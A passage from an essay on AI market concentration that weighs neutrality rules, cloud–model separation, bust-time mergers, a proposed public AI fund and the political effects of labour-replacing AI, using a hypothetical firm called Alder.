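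One objection is that early rules may protect the wrong market structure. AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* argues that successful innovation determines how many firms a market has, so the number of firms reveals little about whether they will innovate. Shares of spending on models do change fast. OpenAI's fell from half at the end of 2023 to about a quarter two years later. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a badly designed rule could keep newcomers out. Their case for rules is stronger for cloud computing, where three companies have dominated for years, than for models.

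Governments may also want a strong national firm, as Korea did when it proposed an exception to its holding-company rules for chip factories. AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that American firms use competition with China to avoid regulation. Ramzanali and Rajan say that national leadership requires markets that new firms can enter. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* recounts how DeepSeek surprised the American giants, which gives their view some support. But DeepSeek built its model after the American firms had built theirs, so its success does not show that a country could keep the lead with small firms alone.

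### Equal access to models

Several current proposals would let Alder keep all its businesses but regulate how it treats customers. Ramzanali and Rajan want a neutrality rule, under which a firm that sells access to a model may not unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or quality between similar customers, including its own businesses. English courts have imposed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century.

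Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose AI coding tool relied heavily on Claude. In May 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending direct access to some Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson cited limited capacity and a preference for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase later fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another start-up bought the rest of the company.

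The proposed law would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off in this way. It would also stop AI firms from charging customers for switching models, or from using a customer's confidential information to compete with that customer. Firms would have to publish their prices. They could still refuse to serve companies under sanctions, and could still act against fraud or security threats. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) compare the rule to the duties governments placed on railways and telephone companies.

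A neutrality rule would matter most for Alder if it stopped the services arm from getting new models before other law firms. The draft covers which versions of a model customers can use, but it is less clear whether it would cover a model that Alder didn't sell to anyone. Alder could also claim that an unreleased model was too dangerous for outsiders to use. Sometimes that would be true, and a regulator would need enough expertise to tell when it was.

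Equal prices may not produce fair competition either. Suppose the model costs Alder $1 million a year to run for one large client's legal work, and Alder charges everyone $3 million for it. The client pays $3.5 million for the work, and whoever does it has $1 million in other costs. An independent law firm would lose

$3.5 million − $3 million − $1 million = −$0.5 million.

Alder's services arm would record the same loss. But Alder's model unit would make $2 million from the services arm's payment, so the company as a whole would earn $1.5 million. Alder could therefore drive out the law firm while charging it the same price as its own services arm.

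Narechania and Sitaraman note that a firm can evade an access duty by charging everyone a prohibitive price, and that regulators have sometimes set prices directly. The state commissions that regulated Insull's utilities did this for electricity. To set prices for an AI model, regulators would have to decide how much of the training cost each customer should bear, and decide again whenever a new model came out.

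One objection to the whole approach is that customers can already choose another supplier. Windsurf, for example, now offers more than 20 models. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which one firm after another dominates. A start-up that loses access to the best model for six months may fail before a rival model catches up. This is plausible for software tools, since some frustrated users did leave Windsurf, but one case can't show how often it happens. Neutrality seems worthwhile because it would quickly give customers some protection, even if it did little to reduce Alder's size.

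Suppliers of data could also bargain with Alder together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and other producers of information form bodies to negotiate how AI firms may use their work. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so a producer who bargains alone usually gets a poor price. Ten drugmakers that pooled data from their failed experiments could demand payment from Alder and a promise that its drug company would not see the data. The pool would be a kind of cartel too, and Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or relax antitrust rules for it. The pool would lose bargaining power if one drugmaker made its own deal, or if Alder produced enough data in its own laboratory.

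### Separating clouds from models

Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is often better than equal access. Like Khan, they consider it easier to enforce, and they add that customers may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on. They would start with cloud computing. Cloud companies would rent out computers to everyone, much as utilities sell electricity, and stay out of models and applications.

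The conflict of interest they want to remove is real. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, a Federal Trade Commission investigation found that a cloud company gave its AI partner priority over a start-up for scarce chips. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests going further, with options that include barring model companies from other AI markets and chip designers from investing in AI developers.

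If both of Alder's investors had to sell their combined $200 billion of shares, the cloud company would no longer profit from favouring Alder, and Alder would be freer to buy computing elsewhere. Alder's power over law firms and hospitals would not shrink, and it might grow, because its most powerful suppliers would have lost their influence over it.

The main objection is that cloud and chip companies funded much of the existing competition, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Without that money, the leading models might have come only from companies such as Google and Meta, which could fund the work themselves. The objection has weakened as AI firms have found other investors, and a listed firm can also sell shares to the public. But a new AI firm might still need backing from a cloud or chip company, so a ban that didn't exempt small firms could protect the existing leaders.

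A separation would affect Google most, because it designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains models. It could keep the cloud business and sell the model business, or the reverse. The buyer would need to be rich enough to continue the work but not already dominant, and this requirement was one of the problems in the advertising case.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a public option, meaning a cloud service run by the government alongside the private ones. Researchers and small firms could use it without relying on a competitor, and private companies would have some reason to keep prices down. It would have to be very large to help anyone train a leading model, and the government would then decide who got the computing power.

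### What a bust would do

The balance could change quickly if investment in AI collapsed. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Suppose Alder's revenue falls by 30%, to $35 billion. It owes the cloud company $20 billion a year under a long contract and has $25 billion of other annual costs, so it loses $10 billion a year. The cloud company is Alder's largest creditor, owns 15% of it and has cash when few others do. It could offer to cancel the debt in return for control. A competition authority might find this hard to block, because American merger policy can allow a purchase when the target would otherwise fail.

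Past crashes have strengthened some business groups and shrunk others. After Japan's Suzuki group failed in 1927, Mitsui and Mitsubishi bought its best companies and grew more powerful. When credit tightened in Israel after 2008, groups had to sell businesses and became smaller. The outcome depended largely on who could afford to buy. The richest likely buyers of a failing AI firm are the largest technology companies, so an AI crash may be more like Japan's than Israel's and make those companies more powerful.

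Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also expresses doubt that a bust would spread the benefits of AI widely, as some earlier infrastructure busts did. It describes open-weight models as a possible exception, because other firms could build on them even if their developers failed. Those firms would still need computers to run the models.

Governments could decide in advance which companies may not buy a failing AI firm. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants them to prepare to refuse rescues as well. But a strict rule of either kind could destroy a useful firm or leave its model with a buyer that can't protect it. A temporary public administrator could keep the model running and secure while looking for an acceptable buyer. In Korea, creditors kept a failing chipmaker alive for a decade before SK bought it. This saved the business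 but added it to one of the country's largest groups.

### Public ownership

Another approach would leave AI firms whole and give the public part ownership. On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a public fund that would own 50% of the largest AI companies. His stated reason is that a few rich owners should not determine the future of AI without democratic input (Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). He also wants the public's representatives to be able to block decisions that would harm Americans (NPR, *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*).

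Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The president would nominate a seven-person commission to represent the public, and the Senate would confirm its members. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to receive a 5% annual dividend of $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. The companies would have to pay the same amount to their other shareholders, for a total of $700 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of only about $100 billion in July, so most of the money would have to come from other companies or from future growth.

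The general idea has unusually wide support. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to such a fund, according to another article from Fortune (2026). PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026) reports that President Trump has also expressed interest in public stakes. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says Sam Altman has suggested a much smaller stake, with each leading AI company giving the government 5%.

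The government would then own part of the firms it regulates, a conflict Abdullahi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If the public owned half of Alder and regulators blocked a dangerous model, a 10% fall in Alder's value would cost the public fund $50 billion, compared with $5 billion if the public owned 5%. Korea's government had a similar problem when its banks had lent so much to the chaebol that the government could not risk letting the groups fail. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public stakes as insurance against regulation and weak profits. Sharma adds in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that a stake would weaken market discipline and inflate the bubble further.

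The 50% version would also let one owner influence every large AI company, which would be a new form of economy-wide concentration. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* makes this its main complaint. South Africa's experience gives the complaint some support, since the Guptas gained influence over the budgets of state companies through those companies' board members. The commission would be formally independent, but a president who chose its members could gain similar influence over AI.

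Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership. Supporters can also point out that private owners answer to even fewer people than a commission would. If the aim is only to share profits, the fund could hold shares without votes, or the government could raise a tax on AI profits. Either would avoid giving seven people so much control. But the government would still lose money when it restrained the firms, and it would give up the power to block harmful decisions, which is a large part of what Sanders wants.

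### If owners no longer need workers

Every measure discussed so far depends on governments still having reasons to restrain powerful owners on behalf of everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could weaken those reasons. Governments now benefit when their citizens are healthy and educated, because such people work better, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

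Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of national income as wages and owners receive the other $40. If the government taxes wages at 30% and owners' income at 20%, it collects $18 from workers and $8 from owners, so workers provide 69% of the revenue. If AI reduces wages to $10 and owners get $90, workers pay $3 and owners pay $18, and the workers' share of revenue falls to 14%.

Owners whose staff are AI systems would also need the cooperation of far fewer people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. That many workers can strike, quit or tell journalists what they have seen.

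In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a more extreme version as a tail risk. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies a separate, looser set of laws. This helps the companies buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, in what he calls an "AI black hole". Because AI matters for national security, the state then makes the companies part of its security apparatus. The companies could pressure a whole country by cutting off its access to AI, much as a general strike does by withdrawing labour.

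The history of business groups hardly tests this. ITT had almost 400,000 employees, and Korea's groups were hard to punish partly because so many people worked for them. The closest parallel may be Russian oil, which produces a lot of revenue with relatively few workers. After the state took over Yukos, its revenue strengthened the government without giving citizens more influence. But Russia still needed people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so even this case tests only a small part of the argument.

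There are good reasons to doubt that events will go this far. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Competition could also make strong AI cheap enough for most people to use. Citizens would still have votes, which are a real protection, though they would matter less if wealthy owners could influence what voters heard and which candidates had money.

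If the argument is right, breaking up AI firms would not be enough, because ten competing owners could replace workers as thoroughly as one. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool, but he acknowledges that the loss of dependence on workers could happen even if AI companies face competition. Measures that share income or ownership would address that loss more directly. Anthropic also accepts, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that very high unemployment would require new taxes and ways to share the revenue, perhaps including basic income or public funds, though the company would gain from being seen as responsible on this issue.

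Such measures work best if governments adopt them while workers still have bargaining power. 80,000 Hours warns that they could also backfire. In its fictional scenario, the American government puts all AI development under a council to keep ahead of China. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI systems that advise the other members, and within a few years its executives are powerful enough to take over the council.
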